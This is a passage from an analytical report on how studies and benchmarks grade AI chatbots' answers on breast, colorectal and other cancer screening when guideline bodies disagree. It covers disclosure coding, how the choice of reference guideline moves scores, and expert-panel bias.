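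An answer is harder to classify when it opens "Yes, have a mammogram every year" and reaches the other bodies three paragraphs later. A woman who has what she came for may stop reading before then. The demonstration answer in *ARCagent*, from a system built to reveal conflicts, follows the same order. It first tells the user that current major guidelines no longer recommend graded exercise therapy for ME/CFS, and only then reports that Germany's IQWiG found some short-term benefit, with low certainty. Coders should count such an answer as disclosure if the later passage sets out who advises what, and should record where that passage comes. They should count a closing line that "some organisations suggest otherwise" as a bare mention. Finding out whether the order changes what women take away would require a study with real readers.

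Some answers are accurate in every word and still hide the dispute. "The USPSTF and the American College of Radiology both recommend mammograms from 40" is true, and it sounds like a consensus. It belongs with the named one-body answers, although it names two bodies, because she learns of no difference between them. *ARCagent* prints a real example. Asked whether guidelines still recommend graded exercise therapy, Grok-4.20 cited Britain's NICE and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), both cautioning against it, and left out IQWiG. The paper rightly marks the conflict as missing. (Its discussion also describes Grok as treating the therapy as established, which doesn't match the answer it prints.)

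"Some experts say start at 40, others say 50" falls between disclosure and a bare mention, because it gives the positions but doesn't name the bodies that hold them. Coding it as a bare mention, with a note that it included the positions, keeps the disclosure code strict. "It depends on your risk factors" doesn't qualify as a bare mention, because it attributes the variation to the woman asking rather than to disagreement between guideline bodies. It is also a poor answer if her question already stated that she is at average risk.

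When a chatbot searches the web, the links under its answer may lead to all four guidelines while the text gives only one. Few people will open four links to check whether an answer is complete, so the code should depend on the text, not the links.

Searching thousands of answers for the names of the bodies or for phrases such as "guidelines vary" would credit the false consensus above and miss disclosures worded in ways the tester didn't expect. In *ARCagent*, a keyword search gave systems an average of 73.2% on the benchmark, about ten points below the human graders' 83.3%. An LLM rater averaged 83.1%, but some of its errors cancelled out in that average. For example, it scored one model 3.4 points too high and another 3.3 too low, so a tester should still check a sample by hand.

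### How radiologists graded ChatGPT in 2023

An early test of ChatGPT on breast screening shows what happens when a study has no code for disclosure. Hana Haver and colleagues wrote 25 questions about breast cancer prevention and screening. They based the questions on their clinical experience and the BI-RADS Atlas, the standard manual for reporting breast images (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI tool ChatGPT shows great promise in breast imaging*). They put each question to ChatGPT three times in February 2023 (University of Maryland, *ChatGPT Could Help Answer Health Questions, Per Study*), and *Radiology* published their results that April.

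Three breast radiologists then used their clinical judgement to grade each set of three answers as appropriate, inappropriate or, if the content changed from one answer to the next, unreliable. They considered two uses for the answers, as material for a hospital website and as a chatbot's reply to a patient. They graded 22 of the 25 sets as appropriate for each use, according to Physician's Weekly's *ChatGPT Mostly Accurate for Breast Cancer Prevention, Screening Questions* (2023).

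The inappropriate answer was that women should delay a mammogram for four to six weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, advice that had changed a year earlier. Of the two unreliable sets of answers, one was about where to get screened and the other was about the question "How can I prevent breast cancer?", as worded by Euronews (2023).

None of the three failures involved disagreement between guideline bodies, although the researchers had noticed that ChatGPT left it out. Haver said in the university's announcement that ChatGPT gave only the ACS's recommendations on screening and omitted the differing ones from the CDC and the USPSTF. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can ChatGPT Provide Appropriate Information on Mammography and Other Breast Cancer Screening* reports that the paper made a similar point about the ACR and the USPSTF. It adds that ChatGPT drew on the ACS's guidelines for screening advice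 that the radiologists judged appropriate, so answers that named only one body were still accepted.

The radiologists judged whether a patient could safely read the answer. By that standard, it was reasonable to accept the ACS's advice, which is a respectable guideline and does no obvious harm to a woman who follows it. But the answer doesn't tell her that the USPSTF at the time left the choice to her until 50, or that the ACR recommended screening every year from 40. The 88% measures whether answers were appropriate, not whether they disclosed the disagreement.

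Accounts of the study identify two questions on which the guideline bodies disagree. Mikhail (2023), in *ChatGPT gave advice on breast cancer screenings in a new study*, lists the age at which to begin screening and how often to have mammograms. A question on dense breasts may be a third, if it asked what to do about density rather than what density means, which nobody disputes. If the radiologists had marked the two clear cases wrong for omitting the other bodies' recommendations, the score would have fallen only from 22 to 20 of 25, or 80%. With so few disputed questions, even a model that never disclosed a disagreement could score above 90%.

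Asking the question three times didn't expose the omission either. The "unreliable" grade penalises answers that change between runs, so a model that gives only the ACS's schedule every time looks dependable. A model that gave all the positions in one run and only the ACS's in the next two could have received a worse grade, even though some women would have learned more from it.

The same group later had ChatGPT rewrite its material in plainer language, and AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT shows promise for improving breast cancer education materials* reports that the simpler versions remained clinically appropriate overall. Simplifying could easily remove a second or third guideline, and a grade for appropriateness might not reflect the omission.

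*Assessing the Responses of Large Language Models (ChatGPT-4, Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot)* (Tepe and Emekli, 2024) lists all 20 of the common breast imaging questions it used. Only one, "At what age should I begin breast cancer screening?", is directly about a conflict over when or how often to screen. Another is whether a woman who has an ultrasound or MRI can stop "doing yearly mammograms", which presupposes the ACR's interval. Most of the others are about topics such as biopsies, cysts and implants.

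Two radiologists agreed on a mark from 1 to 5 for each answer. ChatGPT-4 averaged 4.95, against 3.95 for Gemini and 3.65 for Copilot. ChatGPT-4 lost only one point over the 20 questions, so its answer on the starting age got at least a 4. A 5 was only for answers that left the patient with no significant questions. A strict marker could take that to require telling the patient that guideline bodies disagree, but the scale doesn't mention this, and the marks don't show whether ChatGPT-4 did it.

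### Women of 75 and over

Disagreement is wider still for older women, because the bodies differ on whether to screen them at all. When researchers first tested ChatGPT on this age group, the USPSTF and the ACS held much the same positions as they do now. *It's something I'll do until I die*, a study of why older women keep having mammograms, reports that the ACP went further than it does today and supported stopping at 75. *Primary care provider perspectives on screening mammography in older women* reports that the ACR supported continuing to screen while life expectancy was five to seven years.

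Braithwaite, Karanth and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Accuracy in Providing Screening Mammography Recommendations among Older Women*, began from this disagreement. They put questions and short patient cases to ChatGPT three times in a row. A panel of experts from several disciplines who work on breast screening and ageing graded the answers by majority, using the same three labels as Haver's radiologists. The panel found 11 of 17 answers appropriate, three inappropriate and two unreliable, and reached no majority on the remaining one.

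The abstract describes 16 items (12 questions and 4 cases), but its results add up to 17, and it doesn't explain the extra one. The discrepancy has little effect on the overall result, since 11 of 16 would be 69% instead of 65%. Braithwaite and colleagues published the study later in 2024 as a short article in the *Journal of the American Geriatrics Society*.

The meaning of "appropriate" is a bigger difficulty. The panel based its ratings on the answers' content, their consistency and its own clinical judgement, and the abstract lists no separate criterion for telling a woman that guidelines vary. An answer could have passed whether it advised a healthy woman of 76 to continue or to discuss stopping. The score is well below the 88% in Haver's study, but the panel and questions were different, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from the disagreement between guidelines.

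Nickel and colleagues found a similar weakness at this age when they tested GPT-3.5 in March 2024. They asked about the benefits and harms of screening. When the prompt gave only the woman's age, the answers fully matched the USPSTF's 2016 statement on 9 of 9 breast criteria at 45, 5 of 7 at 60 and 1 of 7 at 75. ChatGPT contradicted the USPSTF on six criteria, all from the prompt about a woman of 75. Two were benefits of screening, which Nickel and colleagues marked as hallucinated, meaning made up or irrelevant. The other four were harms: false positives, biopsies, overdiagnosis and overtreatment. None of the study's 60 criteria covered whether the answer mentioned another body.

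Referrals also need more careful coding at age 76. *It's something I'll do until I die* reports that although US professional guidelines differ, they support an individual decision after a balanced discussion of benefits and harms. An answer that says "Talk to your doctor about whether to continue" is therefore close to what the guidelines agree on. It still doesn't disclose the disagreement, and if it omits the benefits and harms, it offers little of the discussion the guidelines support.

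### Direct measurements in newer models

None of these screening studies reports how often a model discloses a disagreement, and studies that do so for any screening topic appear to be rare. The closest measurement in recent models is about treatment and comes from the *ARCagent* benchmark, which has a category of questions on conflicts between ME/CFS guidelines. Before the test, annotators listed the key points a good answer to each question should contain. An LLM rater then checked each answer for each point three times, and the majority verdict counted.

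| System | Average share of key points covered, conflict questions |
|---|---|
| ARCagent (Grok-4.20 with guideline search and conflict flags) | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% |
| Grok-4.20 | 87.6% |
| ARCagent's simpler version, which searches guidelines first | 86.2% |
| Med-PaLM 2, an older medical model | 73.1% |

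These high scores suggest that recent general models can provide a good deal of information about the conflicting positions, but the scores don't measure how often answers disclose the disagreement. An answer that covered nine of ten key points but missed the one about the opposing body would score 90% without revealing the conflict. Some of the questions also hint at the disagreement, for example by asking why guidelines use different names for the illness, whereas a woman's question about mammograms would not.

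Grok's score on conflict questions rose when the system searched the guidelines and also had a list of known conflicts and an instruction to present both sides whenever the retrieved guidelines disagreed. Searching the guidelines alone did not raise the score. Being told to look for the disagreement seems to matter more here than access to the documents.

Other recent studies of disputed questions use formats that do not test whether a model discloses the disagreement. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) compared answers from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and two other models with experts' votes at a breast cancer conference. The 81 questions were multiple choice, so an answer could match the experts' most popular option but could not show that they were split. *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language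 Models in Guideline-Concordant Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing* acknowledges that European and American urologists differ on whom to test for prostate cancer and how often, but, as its title indicates, it focuses on concordance.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly probably won't reveal that doctors disagree about the answer. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put each of a set of clinical decisions ten times to 12 models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the typical model, at least nine of the ten decisions agreed in 82% of cases, and the models' decisions did not vary more on the cases that divided physicians. This is more consistent than the behaviour Landon and colleagues saw in 2025. Someone who asks again to be sure will therefore probably get the same recommendation. The study measured decisions, so its models may still have mentioned a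 disagreement in their explanations.

The older screening studies don't show whether current chatbots reveal the disagreement. Haver's result is for ChatGPT as of February 2023, and Nickel's is for GPT-3.5. Newer models have replaced both, and the USPSTF and the ACP have since issued new guidelines. A current chatbot may name all four bodies without prompting, or it may now give only the USPSTF's advice instead of only the ACS's. Either answer would probably be rated appropriate.

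## How the choice of grading reference changes the score

To rate an answer as "appropriate" or "concordant", researchers compare it with a grading reference, which may be a guideline, an answer key or a panel's judgement. Any respectable reference should produce the same score on a settled question. But when guideline bodies disagree, as they do on how often a woman of 42 should have a mammogram, an answer can be right by one reference and wrong by another, so the score depends partly on which body the researchers chose.

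### An invented example

In a hypothetical test, a tester asks a chatbot "I am 42, how often should I have a mammogram?" 100 times. Forty answers say every year, 35 say every two years, and 25 tell her to weigh the benefits and harms with her doctor and decide for herself. None mentions that guideline bodies differ.

The tester then grades the same views on a broader question, whether a woman in her forties should have regular mammograms at all. "Every year" and "every two years" both count as "yes".

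| Grading reference | Concordance on "how often?" | Concordance on "at all?" |
|---|---|---|
| ACR | 40% | 75% |
| USPSTF | 35% | 75% |
| ACP | 25% | 25% |

On the broader question, the ACR and the USPSTF no longer disagree, and both differ more from the ACP. The chatbot's answers are the same in both columns.

The first column also understates how much depends on the reference, because two references can give similar scores while marking most answers differently. Switching from the ACR to the USPSTF changes the marks of 75 answers, 40 from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right, but lowers the score by only five points.

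The ACS guideline is harder to use as a reference here, because it gives a 42-year-old woman the option of yearly mammograms without firmly recommending them. A marker could accept answers that recommend yearly mammograms (40% concordance), answers that leave the choice to the woman (25%), or both (65%).

### How far two references can move a score

In a longer test, most questions are usually settled, which limits how much the reference can matter. Let *d* be the share of questions that are discordant, and *s* the share of settled questions that the model gets right. On the discordant questions, let *a* be the share of answers that match body A and *b* the share that match body B. Then

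$$\text{score}_A = (1-d)\,s + d\,a \qquad\qquad \text{score}_B = (1-d)\,s + d\,b$$

The settled part is the same in both, so it cancels out:

$$\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B = d\,(a-b)$$

Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so the two scores can differ by at most *d*. With 3 discordant questions in 25, roughly the mix in Haver's test of ChatGPT, the limit is 3/25, or 12 percentage points. A model reaches this limit only by giving A's advice on all three discordant questions and B's on none. If some questions carry more points than others, *d* is the discordant questions' share of the total points.

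With only three disputed questions out of 25, the choice of reference can change the score by at most 12 percentage points. A model that gets all 22 settled questions right and always follows the ACR would score 100% against the ACR and 88% against the USPSTF. Both look like good results, so a tester is unlikely to notice a problem. On the three disputed questions alone, the scores would be 100% and 0%, so a tester should report those questions separately.

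The choice of reference can change comparisons between models more than it changes a single model's score. Suppose a second model also gets the settled questions right but always follows the USPSTF. The first model leads by 12 points when the tester grades by the ACR and trails by 12 under the USPSTF. The gap between two models can therefore change by up to twice *d*, which is enough to reverse many rankings.

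All of this assumes the marking is otherwise the same. If the second reference covers different questions, or the second marker is stricter about partial answers, the score can change by more than *d*.

### One set of answers, four colorectal guidelines

Few studies grade the same answers against more than one guideline body. *Dr. GPT will see you now* (Huo et al., 2024) did so for colorectal cancer screening. In July 2023, the researchers, working from Ontario, gave nine patient cases to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Bing Chat, Google Bard and Claude 2. They asked about each case once as a doctor and once as a patient using everyday language, without naming a guideline body.

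Two researchers independently compared the answers with the guidelines of the USPSTF, the ACS, the Canadian Cancer Society and the US Multi-Society Task Force, a joint panel of American digestive disease societies. An answer matched a guideline if it recommended what the guideline recommended or called it reasonable, but not if it only told the user to see a doctor.

Four of the cases were people at average risk, aged 44, 49, 53 and 77. Only the 49-year-old divided the guidelines. The USPSTF and the ACS start screening at 45, while the Canadian guideline and the Multi-Society guideline that the team used start at 50. These are the results for the advice to doctors:

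| Chatbot | USPSTF or ACS, 4 cases | Canadian Cancer Society, same 4 | Multi-Society Task Force, same 4 | Multi-Society Task Force, all 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Google Bard | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Bing Chat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In their answers to the doctor, ChatGPT and Bard recommended screening at 49, so their scores fell from 75% to 50% when the reference changed. This 25-point drop was the largest possible, because only one of the four cases was discordant. Bing Chat and Claude 2 gave the doctor no usable advice about the 49-year-old, which was wrong under every guideline, so their scores did not change and ChatGPT lost its lead over Bing Chat. In the answers to patients, ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 each lost one case under the Canadian guideline, and Bing Chat lost none.

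The last column shows that a reference can raise the score by covering more cases. The Multi-Society guideline has advice for people with a family history of the disease, so it applied to all nine cases. When advising doctors, ChatGPT got the five family-history cases right, which raised its score to 7 out of 9, or 78%. This is higher than its 75% against the USPSTF, even though on the four cases that both guidelines cover, it got only 2 right against the Multi-Society guideline and 3 against the USPSTF.

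Huo's team used the Multi-Society Task Force's 2017 guideline, but that body had already lowered its starting age for screening to 45 before the test. Its apparent conflict with the USPSTF was therefore between an old guideline and a newer one, whereas the Canadian conflict was real. The team also coded ChatGPT's answers about the 49-year-old as giving no meaningful advice in the Canadian table, but as recommendations to screen in the other tables. This looks like a mistake, and it doesn't affect the score.

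Every chatbot and every guideline recommended screening for the 53-year-old, but the chatbots differed when the researchers asked which test to use and how often. For doctors, ChatGPT recommended a yearly stool test, in line with the USPSTF, and Bing Chat recommended one every two years, in line with the Canadian guideline. If the tables had included this follow-up question, another of the four cases would have counted as discordant. The percentages are very rough because each case is worth 25 percentage points, but the study isolates the effect of the reference better than comparisons between separate studies can.

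### Why scores from different studies can't be ranked

Two studies of breast screening used different references, one the ACR and the other the USPSTF. Comparing their results therefore may not show whether ChatGPT's answers are closer to one body's recommendations.

*Evaluating ChatGPT as an Adjunct for Radiologic Decision-Making* (Rao, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the ACR's Appropriateness Criteria, which rate each imaging test for a given kind of patient as "usually appropriate", "may be appropriate" or "usually not appropriate". The researchers tested the version of ChatGPT released on January 9, 2023, on breast cancer screening and breast pain. Three people each entered every prompt once in a fresh session. Two scorers marked the answers independently and always agreed.

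They used two formats. In the open-ended format, they asked for the single most appropriate imaging procedure and scored the answer from 0 to 2. If ChatGPT named several procedures, they averaged the scores. In the select-all format, they listed the tests in the ACR's criteria, asked how appropriate each one was, and gave a point for each correct judgement. For a woman at average risk, the list had seven tests, from mammography to a PET scan.

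| Topic | Open-ended, average out of 2 | Select-all, share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer screening | 1.83 | 88.9% |
| Breast pain | 1.125 | 58.3% |

The two columns measure different abilities. The open-ended prompt is closer to a real question, but one good suggestion earns full marks. The select-all prompt also tests whether the model can reject unsuitable scans. In the one breast pain case where the ACR advises no imaging, ChatGPT recommended imaging in both formats. Because the open-ended format averages scores, a model that also disclosed another body's preferred test would lose marks if the ACR rated that test lower.

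The screening prompts covered which test to use, but not when to start screening or how often to repeat it. The sample prompt for average risk gives no age. Mammography is the basic screening test in all four breast guidelines, so a grader using the USPSTF guideline would probably have accepted it too. The 88.9% score therefore measures how well ChatGPT chose scans, and is almost no evidence of whether it would recommend the radiologists' schedule over others.

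In a test by Nickel and colleagues, ChatGPT fully matched the USPSTF on 43 of the 60 criteria for breast and prostate screening (71.7%) and partly matched it on 3. It did about equally well on breast screening (21 of 30) and prostate screening (22 of 30). It scored zero on all six criteria about the benefits of prostate screening.

This result is no better a measure of whether ChatGPT takes sides. Of the 30 breast criteria, 29 concern benefits and harms, such as false positives and overdiagnosis. Guideline bodies generally agree that these exist but disagree about how much they matter. The remaining criterion concerns the recommendation itself. ChatGPT got full marks on it for telling a woman of 45 that the decision was an individual one, in line with the USPSTF's 2016 statement. Weeks after the test, the USPSTF began to recommend a mammogram every two years from age 40, so the same answer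 would no longer match. If nothing else in the marking changed, the overall score would fall from 43 to 42 out of 60, a loss of 1.7 percentage points. Nickel and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single reference that has since changed, but defend the choice by saying that the USPSTF's recommendations are arguably the best known internationally.

| Study | Model | Reference | What one mark is for | Result |
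|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | ChatGPT, January 2023 | ACR | Judging one scan for one kind of patient | 88.9% |
| Nickel and colleagues | GPT-3.5, March 2024 | USPSTF | Stating one benefit, harm or recommendation | 71.7% |
| Huo's team | GPT-3.5, July 2023 | Four colorectal guidelines | Deciding whether to screen one patient | 50% to 78% |

The 17-point gap between the first two rows could come from differences in the model version, the questions, the unit of marking or the reference, and the studies provide no way to separate their effects. The reference is probably one of the smaller causes, because few marks depended on a disputed point.

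How graders score partly correct answers can reverse a ranking. In *Dr. LLM Will See You Now*, Zeng, Steinke and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-4.5 the same 54 prompts on colorectal screening and follow-up from four countries on a single day. They marked each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect by the standards of the country where the prompt was entered.

| Country | Fully correct | At least partially correct |
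|---|---|---|
| Italy | 63.0% | 90.7% |
| United Kingdom | 55.6% | 87.0% |
| Canada | 50.0% | 92.6% |
| Romania | 40.7% | 100% |

Romania ranks last when only full matches count, but first when partial matches are included. Italy and Romania had no national guideline detailed enough for every case, so two colorectal surgeons from each country judged the answers instead. ChatGPT also produced new answers in each place, so the score differences reflect changes in both the answers and the reference. To isolate the effect of the reference, the researchers would have had to grade the same answers against all four standards.

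### Expert panels as hidden references

Some studies name no guideline. Haver's three radiologists and Braithwaite and colleagues' panel graded ChatGPT's answers by clinical judgement. A panel can accept a sensible response that a rigid answer key would reject, but its members have their own views on mammograms, and surveys show that these views vary by specialty.

| Share of US doctors who... | Gynaecologists | Internists | Family doctors |
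|---|---|---|---|
| often or always recommend mammograms at 40 to 49 | 94% | 81% | 84% |
| often or always recommend them at 70 and over | 86% | 67% | 59% |
| recommend starting at 40 instead of 50 | 92% | 65% | 64% |
| recommend yearly instead of two-yearly mammograms | 98% | 77% | 74% |

The first two rows come from a 2009 survey of doctors, reported by Yasmeen, Romano and colleagues (2012) in *Screening mammography beliefs and recommendations*. Only 5.7% of the invited doctors took part, so the figures may not be typical. The last two rows show a similar divide and come from *Physician Adherence to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force Mammography Guidelines*, a smaller survey with a response rate of 55%. For women aged 50 to 69, Yasmeen and colleagues found no difference between specialties, with more than 95% of the doctors recommending mammograms. The choice of panel, like the choice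 of written guideline, therefore matters most on the disputed questions.

The divide between gynaecologists and internists is wide enough to change a panel's verdict. Suppose a tester asks three randomly chosen doctors from one specialty whether a woman should start at 40 or at 50. If 92% of gynaecologists prefer 40, a panel of gynaecologists has about a 98% chance of a majority for 40. If 65% of internists prefer 40, the chance for a panel of internists is about 72%. These figures assume that doctors grade by their own practice. Many would probably accept an answer they wouldn't give themselves, which would shrink the difference.

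Panel members should be asked whose guidelines they trust, as well as their specialty. Yee (2017), in *'Inexplicably,' doctors support breast screening at 40*, reports a 2016 survey of 871 family doctors, internists and gynaecologists, who were also asked whose guidelines they trusted most. Of those who chose the gynaecologists' own society, 92.9% recommended mammograms to women aged 40 to 44, compared with 86.5% of those who chose the ACS and 60.8% of those who chose the USPSTF, which at the time left the decision to the woman. No more than 26% of the doctors chose any one body. A panel drawn from all three specialties could therefore include followers of several guidelines, and its majority verdict would hide the split.

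These surveys are old, and the USPSTF has since moved its starting age to 40, so the gaps on that question may have narrowed. None of the surveys covers radiologists, who made up Haver's panel. But similar differences persist in other fields. *Disparities in prostate cancer screening practices among general practitioners and urologists*, a recent Spanish survey of 494 doctors, found that 96% of urologists considered the PSA blood test for prostate cancer useful, compared with 44.4% of general practitioners. A chatbot that recommended the test would probably score higher if urologists graded it than if general practitioners did.

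Grading against a written guideline also takes human judgement, because someone has to decide whether an answer matches it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information* compared a chatbot's advice with American cancer treatment guidelines. When graders disagreed, it was mostly because the chatbot's answers were unclear, but the researchers thought different readings of the guidelines may have contributed.

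Experts also depart from guidelines on purpose. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* examined 30 cases in which a hospital's cancer specialists had met to choose a treatment. In 17 of them, both the specialists and ChatGPT fully followed the German guideline. ChatGPT was more likely to depart from the guideline when the specialists did, and it departed seriously in only one of the cases where they had followed it completely. Some answers that look wrong when compared with the written guideline may therefore reflect the same difficulties that led the specialists to depart from it.

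### Benchmarks that take one guideline as the truth

The guideline benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 are far larger than these studies because a program writes their questions and reference answers, using recommendations it extracts from a guideline. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) has 1,586 items built this way from the treatment guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. The researchers can rerun the program on each new edition of the guidelines to get a new test. Clinicians checked a sample of the hardest items and could trace 95% of them to the right place in the guideline. This is good evidence that the items reflect the NCCN's advice, but the clinicians didn't check whether other bodies agree with it.

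An automatic grader can be harsher on disagreement than a human one. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) includes the instructions for an LLM rater that compares answers with recommendations from NICE, which issues guidelines for England's health service. The rater may use only the question, the NICE recommendation and the answer. It gives 5 to a complete and faithful answer and 0 to one that is "contradicted, unsafe, or unrelated". If a tester used this scale to grade answers about mammograms against the USPSTF's recommendation, an answer giving the ACR's yearly schedule could score 0, the same as unsafe advice.

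Naming the guideline in the question largely avoids this unfairness. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes three benchmarks that handle this differently. MEGA-CDP has 7,458 patient cases, each with the guideline that the model must apply, so there is no doubt about which guideline applies. MedGUIDE has 7,747 multiple-choice questions, each with one option that the guideline's decision tree leads to. LungCURE has 1,000 lung cancer cases and uses a clinician's decision as the reference. A high score would mean that a model can apply a given guideline on MEGA-CDP, pick a guideline's conclusion from a list on MedGUIDE, or match a particular clinician's decision on LungCURE.

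Pooling many guidelines makes the reference less partial but can also make it inconsistent. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* draws 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and marks each answer against the guideline its conversation came from. The eight models tested adhered to between 21.8% and 63.2% of the recommendations, with GPT-5 scoring highest. About 22% of the recommendations are Canadian, another 22% British, 19% German and 13% American. If two of these countries disagree and the conversations don't make clear where the patient lives, a model that gives the same advice in both cases will be marked wrong in at least one. The models usually recognised the advice in a conversation, but they could name the guideline it came from at most 30% of the time, so they are unlikely to be able to tell a user that another body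 disagrees.

When answers are graded against a single guideline, errors may also cluster where that guideline is least certain. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested GPT-4o-mini on recommendations from the American Heart Association, which grades both the strength of its advice and the quality of the evidence. The model was right 94% of the time. Of its errors, 101 concerned recommendations based on limited data or expert opinion, and only 3 concerned those with the best evidence. Part of this difference may come from how many recommendations each grade contains, since these are counts rather than rates. Guideline bodies also have the most room to disagree where evidence is weak, as they do about mammograms for women in their forties. Some of the model's errors might therefore have matched another body's advice,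 a possibility the study didn't examine.

There is still a case for grading against a single guideline, because other researchers can check every mark without someone first having to settle conflicts between guidelines. *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, a study of abnormal cervical screening results, criticises earlier work for not building its cases systematically on one guideline, and notes that one study combined five. Fan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of AI chatbots in answering frequently asked questions on cervical cancer*, based their key to 74 questions on three sets of guidelines, from the NCCN, an international federation of gynaecologists and the World Health Organization. Where those bodies differ, such a key either accepts several answers or follows one body, and readers need to know which it does.

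Newer benchmarks have begun to treat some disagreements, mainly those between countries, as legitimate. According to *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), national guidelines reflect local culture, resources and preferences as well as research. For osteoporosis, for example, American doctors use a risk calculator with about 10 variables, while German-speaking countries use one with more than 50. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) has a separate set of cases for regional differences. In these cases, an LLM rater receives a note describing the difference and grades the answer against the recommendation for the relevant region. An answer can also earn the top mark by giving a clinically appropriate alternative, such as an equivalent drug of the same class.

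*JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts the rubrics of an existing health benchmark for Japan. In one question, a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks what screening to have. The original rubric gave points for mentioning other kinds of screening, including mammography. A Japanese reviewer replaced one of these criteria with one that rewards explaining Japan's procedure, which is an annual stool test, followed by a colonoscopy if the result is positive. An answer written for the original rubric could lose points in the Japanese version even if it contains no errors.

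### What each kind of reference rewards

A tester has at least five ways to grade a question on which guideline bodies disagree. They produce scores from 0% to 100% on the 100 invented answers about mammograms at age 42.

| Rule for a correct answer | Score of the invented answers | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Matches one chosen body | 40%, 35% or 25% | Following that body |
| Matches any recognised body | 100% | Staying within respectable opinion |
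| Matches the majority of bodies | None, because the bodies are tied | Giving the commonest advice |
| Matches the guideline of the patient's country | Still 40%, 35% or 25% | Adapting to where the patient lives |
| Discloses the disagreement | 0% | Telling the user that bodies differ and what each advises |

**Grading against one body's guideline** suits a hospital or insurer that has adopted that guideline and wants a chatbot to follow it. The method is also easy to repeat. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* used it to compare models' answers with the USPSTF's recommendations. For a tool meant for the general public, the choice of body is hard to justify on quality alone, because assessments of quality conflict. When Huo's team rated the colorectal guidelines with a standard checklist, the ACS scored 83.3% and the USPSTF 33.3%, but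 two researchers whom Yee quotes on breast screening consider the USPSTF's guidelines the most evidence-based and free of conflicts of interest.

If a marker accepts any recognised body's position, a model loses no marks for following either the ACR or the ACP. But this rule can't distinguish a model that can describe the dispute from one that can't. A chatbot would also get full marks for recommending yearly screening to one woman and screening every two years to the next. The rule is mainly useful for catching advice that no guideline body supports.

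Grading against the majority position doesn't work for mammograms at 42, because the four bodies split two against two, both on whether to recommend starting and on how often to screen. Adding a fifth body could break either tie, so the choice of bodies may decide the answer. The bodies' recommendations also aren't independent. The ACP based its advice on a review of five guidelines, including the USPSTF's, according to The Signal's *Doctor group updates guidance on breast cancer screening* (2026).

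Grading against guidelines from **the patient's own country** is the natural rule when, for example, British and American advice conflict, provided the patient's country is clear from the question. The rule fails when bodies within one country disagree, as they do on mammograms in the United States, because the tester still has to choose a body. It also fails where a country has no detailed guideline. Zeng and colleagues had to turn to surgeons in Italy and Romania for this reason, which brought back the problem of using a panel.

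**Requiring disclosure of the disagreement** is the only grading rule that separates a model that gives one body's advice from a model that reveals the dispute. The answer key must list each body's current position, so it takes more work to write and keep up to date. The tester must also apply the rule only to questions on which the bodies disagree.

A tester who has saved the answers can mark them by several of these rules with little extra work. For the invented chatbot, the tester could report "40% ACR, 35% USPSTF, 25% ACP, none disclosed" in one line, which would show readers how the advice was split and that the chatbot told none of the women about the split.

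## Scoring cautious answers against a definite recommendation

In the invented example, 25 of the chatbot's 100 answers told the 42-year-old woman to weigh the benefits and harms with her doctor. Those answers count as correct under the ACP's guideline but wrong under the USPSTF's. Real chatbots send people to a doctor so often that their scores can depend heavily on how the grader treats such answers. The fullest evidence comes from *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (2026), in which Tim Johnson and Wolfgang Gaissmaier compared models' advice with the USPSTF's entire list of recommendations.

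### How the study worked

Johnson and Gaissmaier tested 35 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI on the 142 recommendations that the USPSTF's website listed in May 2025. They ran 28 models in 2025 and ten in 2026, with three models run in both years.

Each recommendation applies to a particular population, such as men aged 65 to 75 who have ever smoked. GPT-4o wrote one question for each recommendation, from an imaginary user in that population. For example, a 70-year-old man who has smoked asks whether he should be screened for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. The researchers then added a disclaimer in which the user asked only for "non-binding, hypothetical advice" and promised to make the final decision alone. In this baseline test, each model answered each question once.

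The LLM rater, a smaller OpenAI model called GPT-4.1 mini, compared each answer with the USPSTF's recommendation and decided whether the two matched. It rated each answer twice, and the main results include only the answers that got the same rating both times (94% in the first wave and 97% in the second). It also sorted every answer into one of four categories: recommending the service, recommending against it, equivocating or encouraging the user to seek more information or consult someone, and stating that there is too little evidence.

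The imaginary users are a weakness, as Johnson and Gaissmaier acknowledge, because real people word their questions differently. Nickel and colleagues had a panel of consumers discuss and refine their prompts, and *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) recruited 1,298 real participants. Having only one user per recommendation is also a problem for mammography. The USPSTF gives all women from 40 to 74 the same advice, so the age GPT-4o chose for the user determines whether other bodies would agree with that advice.

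### What the models scored

| Concordance with the USPSTF | 2025 (28 models) | 2026 (10 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 66.92% (Gemini 2.5 Flash preview) | 87.77% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
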